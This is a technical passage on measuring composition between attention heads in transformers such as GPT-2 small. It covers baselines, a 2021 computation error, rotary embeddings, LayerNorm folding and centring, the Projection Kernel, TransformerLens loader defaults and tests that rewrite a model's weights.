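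The score depends on how strongly the heads use their shared directions, as well as on which directions they share. If we swap the earlier head's strengths, so that it writes with strength 1 along the third axis and 2 along the first, the later head's key side can still read both. But the direction one head uses more strongly is now the one the other uses more weakly, so the norm of the product falls from √17 to √8, and the score falls to 0.566. The score reaches its minimum of zero when the two heads use perpendicular directions.

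Even heads whose directions match perfectly usually score well below 1. If each head has 64 equally strong directions and the two sets coincide, the score is only 1/√64 = 0.125. A score close to 1 requires one direction to dominate both matrices. Real heads fall between these extremes. For each kind of composition, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small and sorted the 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms of the squared score by size. In many of these pairs, the first 10 to 100 terms made up most of the total. So a high score can come from a few strong directions while the heads' other directions hardly interact.

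The denominator can also affect comparisons between layers. In GPT-2 small, the norm of W_QK is large in the first layer and declines with depth, while the norm of W_OV gradually grows. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that value-composition scores tend to fall as their denominators rise, with a rank correlation of −0.386. A low score between two late heads may therefore partly reflect the norms of their matrices.

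The formula also treats every direction of the residual stream alike. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the root-mean-square length of its output when the input varies equally in all directions, but stream vectors in trained transformers do not vary this way. An earlier head could respond very strongly to a direction that hardly ever occurs in its input, and the score would count that response in full.

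Finally, a norm discards signs. If we replace W_K² by −W_K², all the attention scores change sign, so the later head attends least to the tokens it used to attend to most, but key-composition is still 0.825. Elhage and colleagues therefore checked the sign separately for their induction heads and found that the eigenvalues of the key-composition term were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if the heads attend to matching tokens.

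### The random baseline

Two unrelated heads normally have a nonzero score, because random directions in a finite-dimensional space overlap a little. The expected overlap follows from the sum in the previous section.

Keep the strengths of both matrices fixed, and orient one of them at random in the residual stream. Each u_j is then a random unit vector. Its d squared coordinates along any set of perpendicular axes add up to one and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. Taking v_i as one of the axes gives an average of 1/d for (v_i^T u_j)². Since the weights p_i q_j add up to one, the squared score also averages exactly 1/d, whatever the ranks and singular values are. The root-mean-square score for randomly oriented matrices is therefore

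1/√d,

or 0.036 for GPT-2 small, where d = 768. In the three-dimensional example it is 0.577, so key-composition is above the baseline and query-composition below it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for the average overlap of random subspaces also gives a mean squared score of 1/d if we replace each matrix with the projection onto the 64 directions it uses. Their approximate formula for the variance implies that such scores usually stay within about 1 per cent of 0.036.

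Scores vary much more when a few directions dominate. In the extreme case of one direction per head, the score is the absolute cosine between two random directions, which for d = 768 has a mean of about 0.029 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. A score of 0.06 would be unremarkable for such a pair but far outside the normal range for a pair with 64 equally strong directions. Comparing a score with 1/√d therefore shows whether it is above the typical level, but not how surprising it is. To estimate how surprising a score is for a particular pair of heads, we can apply many random rotations to one of the two matrices and recalculate the score each time.

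Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution with significance tests that treat random orientation as the null hypothesis. Even in the combination of weight matrices whose overlaps came closest to the random prediction, the spread of the overlaps differed noticeably from that prediction.

By default, Elhage and colleagues estimate a baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtract it from each score. In the worked example, subtracting 0.577 leaves 0.247 for key-composition and −0.177 for query-composition. A negative result means less overlap than chance would give, though the later head can still read from the earlier one. In the example, its query side picks up one of the earlier head's two signals. Most heads in their two-layer model composed much less than random matrices would.

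Subtracting this baseline keeps the score invariant, because the baseline depends only on the shapes of the matrices. If we instead made the baseline by shuffling the entries of the trained W_Q and W_K, both the baseline and the corrected score would depend on which member of the orbit we started from, because shuffling doesn't commute with a change of basis.

### Computing the scores from the factors

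GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each with three scores. The direct method forms two 768 × 768 matrices and multiplies them, which takes 768³ (about 453 million) multiplications per score. Almost all of this work is unnecessary because each matrix has rank at most 64. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices as products of their factors and splitting a long product at its narrowest point.

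For key-composition, the product is W_Q^T (W_K W_O) W_V, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. We can find its norm without leaving 64 dimensions:

1. For each head, compute G_Q = W_Q W_Q^T, G_K = W_K W_K^T and G_V = W_V W_V^T once and store them. All are d_head × d_head.
2. For each pair, compute C = W_K W_O, also d_head × d_head.
3. The squared norm of the product is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of G_Q C G_V C^T.
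4. For the denominator, the squared norm of W_QK is the trace of G_Q G_K, and the squared norm of W_OV is the trace of W_O^T W_O G_V.

This takes about 3.7 million multiplications per pair, less than a hundredth as many as the direct method. Query-composition works the same way, with W_Q and W_K swapped. For value-composition, C is the later head's W_V times the earlier head's W_O, and the later head's W_O^T W_O replaces G_Q.

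The intermediate matrices depend on the head basis, but the result doesn't. In the original weights of the worked example, G_Q and G_V are identity matrices and C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the trace of G_Q C G_V C^T is 16 + 1 = 17. After the shear, C has rows (4, 0) and (−4, 1), and its squared entries add up to 33. But G_Q now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the trace is still 17. Leaving out G_Q would make the score depend on the basis.

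### The error in the 2021 diagram

Step 3 uses the identity tr(XY) = tr(YX), which lets us move a factor from one end of a product to the other without changing the trace. XY and YX also have the same nonzero eigenvalues. These identities save a lot of computation for low-rank matrices, because XY may be 768 × 768 while YX is only 64 × 64.

The software error behind the original composition diagram came from a library that Elhage and colleagues wrote to speed up such calculations. The library mistakenly applied the same reordering to the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid. They suggest that whoever wrote the code carried the eigenvalue identity over to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm. To see why this fails, let X have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let Y have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then XY is zero, but YX equals X and has norm 1, even though both products have trace zero.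 The reordering in step 3 is valid because the squared norm of a matrix M is the trace of M^T M, and that step moves a factor around the whole of M^T M, not within M.

For key-composition, the library computed one of two other norms in place of ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖:

- ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖, with the later head's W_Q^T moved to the end
- ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖, with the earlier head's W_V moved to the front

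Both contain the product W_V W_Q^T, which doesn't occur in the correct formula. It measures the overlap between what the earlier head reads at its source token and what the later head's query reads at the current token. In an induction circuit this overlap should be high, because the previous-token head reads the identity of "Ada" at position 4 and the induction head's query reads it at position 20. The faulty calculation therefore gave high scores to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. Elhage and colleagues remark that it had "implicitly computed something quite interesting", although they hadn't intended to measure this.

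The error affected a single diagram. The corrected version keeps the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads. It mainly adds connections to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the team's earlier statement that induction heads in other models can match more than one preceding token.

### Why rotations would not have revealed the error

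The first of the two mistaken quantities is basis-dependent, so the right kind of rewriting of the weights could have exposed it, but other kinds would not. In the worked example, W_K W_OV W_Q^T has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Its norm is √17, the same as the correct product's, so comparing the two formulas on the original weights would show no difference.

A head-basis change turns this matrix into A^(-T) (W_K W_OV W_Q^T) A^T:

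| | Original | After the rotation | After the shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_K W_OV W_Q^T | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) | (4, 0), (−3, 1) |
| Its norm (mistaken) | √17 | √17 | √26 |
| ‖W_QK W_OV‖ (correct) | √17 | √17 | √17 |
| Trace of either product | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rotation leaves the norm unchanged, as any rotation would for any pair of heads, because multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side preserves its Frobenius norm. The faulty code would therefore have passed a test with a thousand random rotations. The shear raises the norm to √26. Dividing by the usual denominator then gives 1.02, but a composition score cannot exceed 1. Replacing the 1 in the corner of A with a larger value s gives a norm of √(17 + 9s²), which grows without limit as s increases.

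Stretching can also fail to expose the mistake. If A doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the mistaken quantity in this example stays at √17 because its matrix is diagonal. A random invertible matrix that isn't aligned with the axes avoids such coincidences.

The test must also change the bases of both heads. The quantity with W_V at the front contains the later head's weights only as W_QK, so no choice of A can affect it, but it does depend on the basis of the earlier head's values. Replacing W_V by B W_V and W_O by W_O B^(-1), with the same shear for B, changes it from √17 to √26.

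Code can compute the wrong composition score and still pass every head-basis test. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), a study of merging separately trained models, treats token vectors as rows instead of columns, as much model code does. All four matrices are then the transposes of those used here, and a change of basis multiplies W_Q and W_K on the right. The product of the value and output matrices, in the order in which they apply to row vectors, is the transpose of W_OV. Anyone who copies the key-composition formula into such code without adjusting it will compute ‖W_QK² (W_OV¹)^T‖, which compares what the later head's keys read with what the earlier head reads, not with what it writes. In the worked example, this gives 0.4 instead of 0.825. The wrong score still depends only on W_QK and W_OV, so head-basis changes leave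 it unchanged. Running the code on a small pair of heads with a known answer, such as the pair above, catches this kind of error.

### Scores in rotary models

In a rotary model, the position rotation R_t comes between W_Q^T and W_K, where t = j − i is the offset from the current token to the source token. W_QK is only the case t = 0. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calls it the static composite and treats it as one member of a family of matrices, one for each offset. Key-composition at offset t is accordingly

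‖W_Q^T R_t W_K W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_Q^T R_t W_K‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head. Query-composition replaces W_QK² by W_Q^T R_t W_K in the same way. Value-composition has no offset, because the rotation doesn't act on values.

These scores are invariant under the changes of basis that a rotary model allows, which scale and rotate each frequency pair separately and so commute with R_t. A general invertible change of basis would alter the scores, but it would also change what the model computes.

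Suppose the later head in the worked example has rotary embeddings, and its two coordinates form one frequency pair that rotates by one radian per position. Query-composition then falls from 0.4 at offset zero to 0.247 for a source token two positions back. Key-composition stays at 0.825 for every offset, but only because W_Q in this example treats the two coordinates alike. The shear now changes the model. It raises key-composition two positions back from 0.825 to 0.877 but leaves the score at offset zero at 0.825. So in a rotary model, an unchanged score at offset zero doesn't show that a rewriting was allowed.

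Published scores often apply only to offset zero. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues include a rotary model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, in their comparisons but define W_QK without position rotation. How much this matters depends on which coordinates a head uses. With 64 coordinates and the usual base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six positions, while the slowest turns by less than eight degrees over a thousand. A head that matches tokens through its slow pairs will have nearly the same score at all ordinary distances, so the score at offset zero is a fair summary. For a head that relies on fast pairs, the score at offset zero may not apply to any of the distances at which the head attends.

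The offset at which an induction head attends depends on the text. In the "Ada Lovelace" example the source token is 15 positions back, but in another text it could be 200 back. It therefore makes sense to compute the score over the range of distances at which the head attends and to report how much the score varies. This adds little work, since each new offset only requires putting R_t between G_Q and C, and between G_Q and G_K in the denominator, with R_t^T at the end of each product.

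## Normalisation and the residual stream: when composition scores do change

Changing the basis inside a head doesn't affect W_QK or W_OV. But a composition score also compares directions in the residual stream, which all layers share and which normalisation layers rescale before each read. Some reparameterisations of the stream and its normalisation layers change the score without changing the model's output.

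### What a normalisation layer computes

In GPT-2, a LayerNorm comes before every attention layer, before every MLP layer and before the final token scores. It processes a stream vector x in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the d coordinates from each coordinate.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of the coordinates, s.
3. Multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. These d numbers are the scale γ.
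4. Add a learned vector, the shift β.

Here **1** is the vector whose entries are all one. Step 1 multiplies x by the matrix C = I − **11**^T/d, which removes the component of x along **1**. Step 3 multiplies by D_γ, the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal. A head's key is therefore W_K (D_γ C x / s + β) + b_K, not W_K x + b_K. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, omits steps 1 and 4 and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

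Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it can be merged into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". This scaling is the division by s, which is different for every input. At any one position, it multiplies the whole stream vector by one factor, so it doesn't change the relative sizes of earlier heads' outputs. The learned scale γ does change them, because it can be large for some coordinates and small for others.

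### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues also point out that we can rotate the residual stream if we rotate every matrix that interacts with it. Let R be a d × d rotation. To turn every stream vector x into Rx:

- multiply everything that writes to the stream by R on the left: the token and position vectors, each W_O, the output matrix of each MLP layer, and the biases added with them
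- multiply everything that reads from the stream by R^T on the right: each W_Q, W_K and W_V, the input matrix of each MLP layer, and the final matrix that produces the token scores.

All layers must use the same rotation R, because their outputs are added together. For each head, W_QK becomes R W_QK R^T and W_OV becomes R W_OV R^T. The key-composition product becomes R W_QK² W_OV¹ R^T, since R^T R in the middle is the identity. Rotations don't change Frobenius norms, so the numerator and denominator stay the same, and so does the score. The same argument works for query- and value-composition.

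This rewriting preserves the model's output only if the normalisation layers treat all directions alike, which a learned scale γ prevents. Suppose, ignoring the division, that γ = (1, 0.25) and the vector is (1, 0). Scaling leaves the vector unchanged. If we rotate it by 45 degrees first, scale it, and rotate it back, we get (0.625, −0.375). To compensate, the layer would have to store a full matrix in place of the d numbers in γ. Moving γ into the reading matrices before rotating solves this, as described below.

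With LayerNorm, R must also commute with the subtraction of the mean. It has to send **1** to itself or to −**1**, or the layer will remove the wrong direction. In GPT-2 small this leaves the rotations of the other 767 dimensions, which have 767 × 766 / 2 = 293,761 free parameters, as in van Nierop's count. Alternatively, we can remove the component along **1** from everything written to the stream. The mean is then always zero, so we can delete the subtraction and use any rotation.

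### Stretching the residual stream

If we replace R with an invertible matrix M that may stretch and shear, weights that write to the residual stream are multiplied by M on the left, and weights that read from it are multiplied by M^(-1) on the right. In a model without normalisation, M and its inverse cancel at every read, so the output is unchanged. But W_QK becomes M^(-T) W_QK M^(-1), W_OV becomes M W_OV M^(-1), and their product becomes M^(-T) W_QK² W_OV¹ M^(-1). This transformation does not generally preserve the norm of any of these matrices.

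If M doubles the third axis in the worked pair of heads from the previous section, the earlier head writes with strength 4 along that axis, and the later head's keys read it with strength 1 instead of 2. Key-composition falls from 0.825 to 0.707, and query-composition falls from 0.4 to 0.171. By stretching the axis further, we can bring both scores as close to zero as we like.

With normalisation, most changes of basis M alter what the model computes. A head still reads W M^(-1) M x = W x, but the layer has divided by the root mean square of Mx instead of x. For example, doubling the third axis doubles the divisor for the stream vector (0, 0, 1), which halves everything the head reads, but has no effect for (1, 0, 0). The attention scores therefore change. The divisor changes by the same factor for all inputs only if M is a rotation multiplied by a number. That number then cancels in the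 division (apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and in the composition score.

Claims about how strongly one head reads another need a measure of length, and a normalisation layer also supplies one, because it divides by ordinary length. Without normalisation, nothing in a model's architecture supplies this measure, so its composition scores are basis-dependent. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that there are methods for removing LayerNorm from a trained model. After its removal, an equivalent set of weights could give very different composition scores.

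### Moving a factor between the scale and the reading matrices

Models with normalisation have freedoms of their own. Let D be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. Replace the scale γ of a normalisation layer by Dγ and its shift β by Dβ. In every head that reads from this layer, replace W_Q, W_K and W_V by W_Q D^(-1), W_K D^(-1) and W_V D^(-1). Each read is then

W D^(-1) (D D_γ C x / s + Dβ) = W (D_γ C x / s + β),

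which is what it was before. The model's output is exactly the same. But if we compute W_QK from the stored matrices without taking the scale into account, it has changed to D^(-1) W_QK D^(-1), and W_OV has changed to W_OV D^(-1).

Suppose the later layer in the worked pair has the scale (1, 1, 0.25), and ignore centring. The stored matrices give 0.825 for key-composition and 0.4 for query-composition. We can write the same model with a scale of (1, 1, 1) if we divide the third columns of W_Q and W_K by four. Only the first row of W_K changes, from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0.5). The norm of W_QK² falls from √5 to √1.25, and the norm of the key-composition product falls from √17 to √2. The scores are now

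- key-composition: √2 / (√1.25 × √5) = 0.566
- query-composition: 0.5 / (√1.25 × √5) = 0.2.

Randomly oriented matrices in three dimensions typically score 0.577, so key-composition is well above chance in one version of the model and slightly below it in the other. The lower score describes the model better, because in both versions the later head receives the third coordinate at a quarter of its strength.

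D can distort the scores without limit. As its k-th entry shrinks towards zero, the k-th diagonal entry of the stored W_QK² dominates that matrix, provided the diagonal entry was nonzero to begin with. Key-composition then tends to the length of row k of W_OV¹ divided by ‖W_OV¹‖, which is the share of the earlier head's output that falls on one arbitrary coordinate.

### Adding the all-ones direction to what a head writes

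LayerNorm subtracts the mean before every read, so a head can add the same number to all d coordinates of the stream without changing the model's output. If we replace W_O by W_O + **1**u^T, for any vector u of length d_head, the head writes W_O z + (u^T z)**1** instead of W_O z, where z is its weighted sum of values. Every later LayerNorm, including the one before the token scores, removes the extra term.

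This changes W_OV¹ to W_OV¹ + **1**w^T, where w = W_V^T u. As we make u longer, the added part dominates and key-composition tends to

‖W_QK² **1**w^T‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖**1**w^T‖) = ‖W_QK² **1**‖ / (√d ‖W_QK²‖),

because ‖w‖ cancels and the length of **1** is √d. Nothing about the earlier head is left in this expression. If we rewrite all the earlier heads in this way, they all end up with nearly the same key-composition with a given later head, whether or not they are part of a circuit with it. The limit measures how strongly the stored W_QK² responds to the mean direction, and LayerNorm removes that direction before the head can read it.

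In the worked pair, with a LayerNorm scale of (1, 1, 1) and u = (10, 0), key-composition falls from 0.825 to 0.627 and query-composition rises from 0.4 to 0.541. Both approach 0.577 as u grows.

Both of these freedoms are small, with 9,216 dimensions each in GPT-2 small. Shifting the scale gives 768 free numbers for each of the 12 attention layers, and the all-ones direction gives 64 for each of the 144 heads. The head-basis changes are far more numerous, but they can't change a composition score.

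### Folding and centring

Both freedoms disappear if we rewrite the weights in a standard way before computing anything. This takes two steps, usually called folding and centring, which Yamagiwa and colleagues derive from the four steps of LayerNorm.

**Folding** moves the scale and the mean subtraction into the reading matrices. It replaces each W_Q, W_K and W_V with W D_γ C and adds Wβ to the corresponding bias. The normalisation layer then only subtracts the mean and divides. Subtracting the mean twice changes nothing, because CC = C. The normalisation layer before the token scores folds into the final matrix in the same way. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its token vectors and its token scores, so a folded GPT-2 needs two separate matrices.

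**Centring** applies C to the writing matrices, replacing W_O with C W_O and b_O with C b_O. This removes only what the next LayerNorm would have removed.

Folding cancels D, because W D^(-1) D D_γ C = W D_γ C. Centring cancels u, because C**1** = 0. The matrix C in the folded reading weights also removes the freedom to add any multiple of **1**^T to the rows of W D_γ. Such an addition has no effect on a vector whose mean is zero.

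Folding and centring are both necessary. If we fold but don't centre, the numerator ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ does not depend on u, because the folded W_QK² ignores the mean direction. But ‖W_OV¹‖ in the denominator still grows with u, so the score can be driven towards zero. If we centre but don't fold, the score still depends on how factors are divided between γ and the reading matrices.

After both steps, the only changes that remain are head-basis changes and rotations that preserve the mean direction, and neither affects the scores. The random baseline becomes 1/√(d − 1), since all the matrices now lie in the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to **1**. For GPT-2 small, this change in the baseline makes no practical difference.

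### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a different measure, the Projection Kernel, which depends only on which directions a head can use, not on how strongly it uses each one. An earlier head can write only to the d_head-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of its W_O, and a later head's keys can read only from the subspace spanned by the rows of its W_K. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap.

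It is defined through principal angles. The first principal angle θ_1 is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, θ_2, is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to θ_m, where m = d_head. The Projection Kernel is

cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_m.

The overlap between the two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and m if they coincide. It equals the sum of the squared entries of U^T U', where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of U' do the same for the second. For queries or values, the rows of W_Q or W_V replace those of W_K.

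The squared composition score is a weighted sum of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and the directions another reads. The Projection Kernel is the same sum with every weight set to one. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula gives an average Projection Kernel of 64²/768 = 5.33, out of a maximum of 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

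Head-basis changes don't affect the Projection Kernel. Multiplying W_O by B^(-1) on the right mixes its columns but preserves their span, and multiplying W_K by A^(-T) on the left does the same for its rows. Rotating the residual stream turns both subspaces together, so the angles between them stay the same. In a rotary model, the position rotation R_t also acts on W_K from the left, so the Projection Kernel has a single value for all offsets, whereas the composition score has one for each offset.

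To get this stability, the measure discards a lot of information about the heads. A direction in the span counts in full even if the head barely uses it. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that all the query, key, value and output matrices in GPT-2 small have numerically full rank. But in some heads, particularly in W_O, the directions differ so much in strength that the effective number of dimensions is noticeably below 64. The Projection Kernel for keys also doesn't depend on W_Q, so it can't show whether the head's queries ever match the signal that its keys pick up.

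Rewriting the normalisation layers can still change the Projection Kernel, although usually by less. A scale that differs between coordinates tilts a subspace unless the subspace lines up with the axes. For example, folding a scale of (1, 1, 0.25) into a key matrix that reads along (0, 1, 1) makes it read along (0, 1, 0.25). The squared cosine between the matrix's read direction and the third axis falls from 0.5 to 0.06.

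Replacing W_O by W_O + **1**u^T, where **1** is the all-ones vector, changes the Projection Kernel by at most 1 out of 64 in GPT-2 small, however long u is. This limit does not apply to the composition score. It holds for the Projection Kernel because the replacement changes what the head writes only when u^T z isn't zero, so the old and new subspaces share at least m − 1 dimensions. The remaining dimension contributes between 0 and 1 to the kernel's sum.

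The table lists the values for the worked pair, where d_head = 2. The first row is for the original matrices, and each other row is for those matrices with one change.

| Change | Key-composition | Query-composition | Projection Kernel, keys | Projection Kernel, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Third stream axis doubled, no normalisation | 0.707 | 0.171 | 2 | 1 |
| Later layer's scale (1, 1, 0.25) folded in | 0.566 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
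| All-ones direction added with u = (10, 0) | 0.627 | 0.541 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| All-ones direction, limit as u grows | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Projection Kernel stays fixed in the second and third rows because all the subspaces in this example line up with the axes. In the last two rows it changes by up to 0.5, which is large relative to its maximum of 2 here but would be small if the maximum were 64.

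### How much the scores change in GPT-2 small

These distortions are possible in principle, but folding may hardly matter in a trained model if its scales are nearly even. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. For each of the three kinds of composition, they ranked all pairs of heads in different layers by composition score and kept the 20 strongest, for 60 connections in total. They did this with the original weights and again after folding and centring, then repeated the procedure with the Projection Kernel.

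| Strongest connections found both before and after | Composition score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Into queries | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Into keys | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Into values | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 16 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

Folding and centring therefore almost completely change a diagram of the strongest query connections, even though they don't affect the model's output. With the original weights, strong connections between distant layers appear only for values. After folding and centring, they also appear for queries and keys, and many pairs of heads are strongly connected through both.

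The change is smaller across complete sets of scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues correlated the scores before and after across all 10,296 pairs of heads, including pairs in the same layer, for each of the 16 ways of pairing one head's query, key, value or output weights with another's. For the Projection Kernel, the correlation averaged 0.989. For the composition score, it was lower wherever query or key weights were involved. The lowest value, 0.546, came from pairing the first head's key weights with the second head's output weights, which isn't one of the three kinds of composition. The top of a ranking, where researchers usually look for circuits, is less stable than these correlations suggest.

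Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open why scores that involve queries and keys change more than scores that involve only values and outputs, although all three reading matrices go through the same folding. Part of the reason may be that the scale enters W_QK twice, as D_γ W_QK D_γ, but W_OV only once, as W_OV D_γ, so uneven scales would distort W_QK more. The experiment applied folding and centring together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

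The result shows that composition scores from raw and folded weights are not interchangeable, though it covers only one small model with LayerNorm. Once the weights have been folded and centred, the score is the same for every equivalent version of the model discussed here, so the result doesn't mean that the score is unreliable in that case. Yamagiwa and colleagues' main comparison of the two measures uses the original weights, so the composition scores in it depend on the basis.

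Even with the Projection Kernel, the link from L8H10 to the queries of L10H6 dropped out of the 20 strongest after folding and centring. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite this link as agreeing with a published circuit. A very small change in score can be enough to move a link past the cut-off at 20.

### A change of default in TransformerLens

Many researchers never decide whether to fold, because they use their software's default settings. The original loading function in TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for inspecting the weights and activations of language models, was HookedTransformer.from_pretrained. It folded the normalisation layers and centred the writing weights by default. A user who loaded GPT-2 with these defaults therefore computed composition scores from the folded version.

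The *TransformerLens 3.0* release notes of 17 April (Larson, 2026) introduce a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps the weights exactly as the model's publisher stored them. Folding and centring are now opt-in. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour, and users who want the old behaviour must call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

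The default depends on the version and the loader:

| Version | Loader | Weights by default |
|---|---|---|
| 2.x | HookedTransformer | folded and centred |
| 3.x | HookedTransformer (deprecated) | folded and centred |
| 3.x | TransformerBridge | raw |
| 4.0, September 2026 | TransformerBridge only | raw |

The last row is based on Yamagiwa and colleagues' report that version 4.0.0 removed the old loader. Larson had announced in April that the removal was planned for the next major version.

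Someone could change the composition scores without noticing by replacing only the loading call in an old notebook. The model would give the same predictions as before, apart from rounding, and each head would have the same attention pattern. The scoring code may also run unchanged, because the new loader has its own all_composition_scores method, listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. But it would presumably score the raw weights, and the results for GPT-2 small suggest that most of the strongest connections could be different. Two papers may report different composition scores for the same model for this reason alone. To compare them, we need to know the library version, the loader and any options the researchers set.

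Folding every model on loading isn't a good solution either. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, which the model selects by a score. Folding introduces small rounding differences, and if these change which blocks are selected, the output can change noticeably. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* therefore recommends skipping this processing for such models when accuracy matters. This needn't affect composition scores, because we can run the model on its raw weights and compute the scores from a separate, folded copy of the attention matrices.

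### What to fold before scoring

In general, a composition score should include every fixed linear operation between one head's W_O and the next head's W_Q, W_K or W_V, and exclude every direction that the model discards. These operations and directions depend on the normalisation layer.

**LayerNorm.** Fold the scale and the mean subtraction into all reading matrices, and centre W_O. The matrices to score are

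- W_QK = C D_γ W_Q^T W_K D_γ C
- W_OV = C W_O W_V D_γ C,

where each head uses the γ of the normalisation layer in front of it. This applies to the earlier head's W_V as well, which is easy to overlook because the two heads interact only through its W_O.

With RMSNorm, we fold the scale but leave out the centring matrix C everywhere. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so heads can pass information along the all-ones direction as they can along any other. Centring W_O would therefore change what the model computes.

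Without normalisation, there is nothing to fold, and the composition score depends on the basis of the residual stream. The score can describe the stored weights, but it can't support a claim about how strongly one head reads another's output unless the researcher also states and justifies a measure of length.

Some models have learned scales in other places too. If a model normalises an attention layer's output before adding it to the stream, that normalisation's scale multiplies W_O on the left. If it normalises queries and keys, their learned scales go between W_Q^T and W_K, next to the position rotation if there is one. In both cases the score leaves out the division itself, as it does for the layers that read from the stream.

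The same folding should be applied before computing the Projection Kernel, although it makes less difference there. In either case, a paper should report the choice along with the scores.

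## Testing a circuit finding by rewriting the weights

A proof can show that a formula gives the same value for every equivalent version of a model. But it can't show that a program computes that formula, and many circuit findings come without a proof. We can check them directly by rewriting the model's weights and computing the finding again. Kim devised a test of this kind for measurements that use gradients, and the same steps work for circuit findings:

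1. Write the finding as a number, a ranking or a decision that a program computes from the model.
2. List the changes to the weights that the architecture allows.
3. Draw some of these changes at random.
4. Apply each one together with the change that compensates for it.
5. Confirm that the model's outputs match the original outputs.
6. Recompute the finding and compare it with the original.
7. Report the changes, the largest difference in the outputs and the difference in the finding.

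If the outputs differ at step 5, the rewritten model isn't equivalent to the original, so a change in the finding would prove nothing. Kim rejects such runs before comparing measurements.

### Stating the finding

The claim that a previous-token head feeds an induction head is too vague to test. A more precise version could be a number, such as the key-composition score of the two heads. It could also be a ranking, in which no other earlier head has a higher key-composition score with the induction head. Or it could be a decision to include the connection in the circuit diagram because the score exceeds a cut-off.

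Rewriting the weights can change gradient lengths, and decisions based on them, while barely changing how examples rank by length. Kim shows this for private training, where engineers cap the length of each training example's gradient to limit what the model can reveal about that example. When Kim rescaled the weights of DistilBERT, a small language classifier, the ranking of examples by gradient length hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.998. But the gradients grew longer, and the decision whether to cap them changed for 19 per cent of examples.

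The program should start from the stored weights and include every step that leads to the finding, such as folding, the random baseline and the cut-off. Any of these steps can make the finding basis-dependent, even if the score is not.

### Drawing the changes

For a model like GPT-2, the list contains a matrix A and a matrix B for each head, reorderings of the heads, and rewritings of the normalisation layers. Kim advises proving on paper that each change is exact, and leaves out changes to normalisation because some are only approximate. But a test of composition scores should include the two rewritings that alter them, since both are exact apart from rounding. One moves a factor between the learned scale and the reading matrices, and the other adds the all-ones direction to what a head writes.

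We can draw rotations uniformly, so that no direction is more likely than any other. We fill an n × n matrix with independent normal random numbers and factor it into an orthogonal matrix Q and an upper triangular matrix R. We then flip the signs of Q's columns so that the diagonal entries of R become positive. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) credits Birkhoff and Gulati with the result that this Q is uniformly distributed. We need the sign correction because the factorisation isn't unique, and the signs depend on the software's convention. *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* includes a short Python function for complex matrices, where a phase replaces the sign. The eigenvalues of ten thousand 50 × 50 matrices from this function matched the theoretical predictions.

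Testing with rotations alone is not enough, because the faulty composition score of 2021 would have passed every such test. Cain (2026) argues more generally in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that a network's hidden representations are defined only up to invertible linear maps, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate.

**General invertible matrices** have no uniform distribution. It would have to treat all scales alike, so a matrix with a size between 1 and 2 would be as likely as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. There are infinitely many such ranges, and their equal probabilities couldn't add up to one. We therefore have to choose how much stretching to allow. A convenient form is

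A = R₁ D R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are uniform random rotations and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The condition number κ of A is its largest stretch divided by its smallest, which here is the largest entry of D divided by the smallest. To get a chosen κ, we space the entries evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1/√κ to √κ. The inverse transpose is R₁ D^(-1) R₂, so we don't need to invert A numerically.

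A matrix of normal random numbers is also almost always invertible, but we can't control its condition number. For a 64 × 64 matrix, the median is roughly 235, and about one draw in eighty has a condition number above 10,000, which adds a lot of rounding error.

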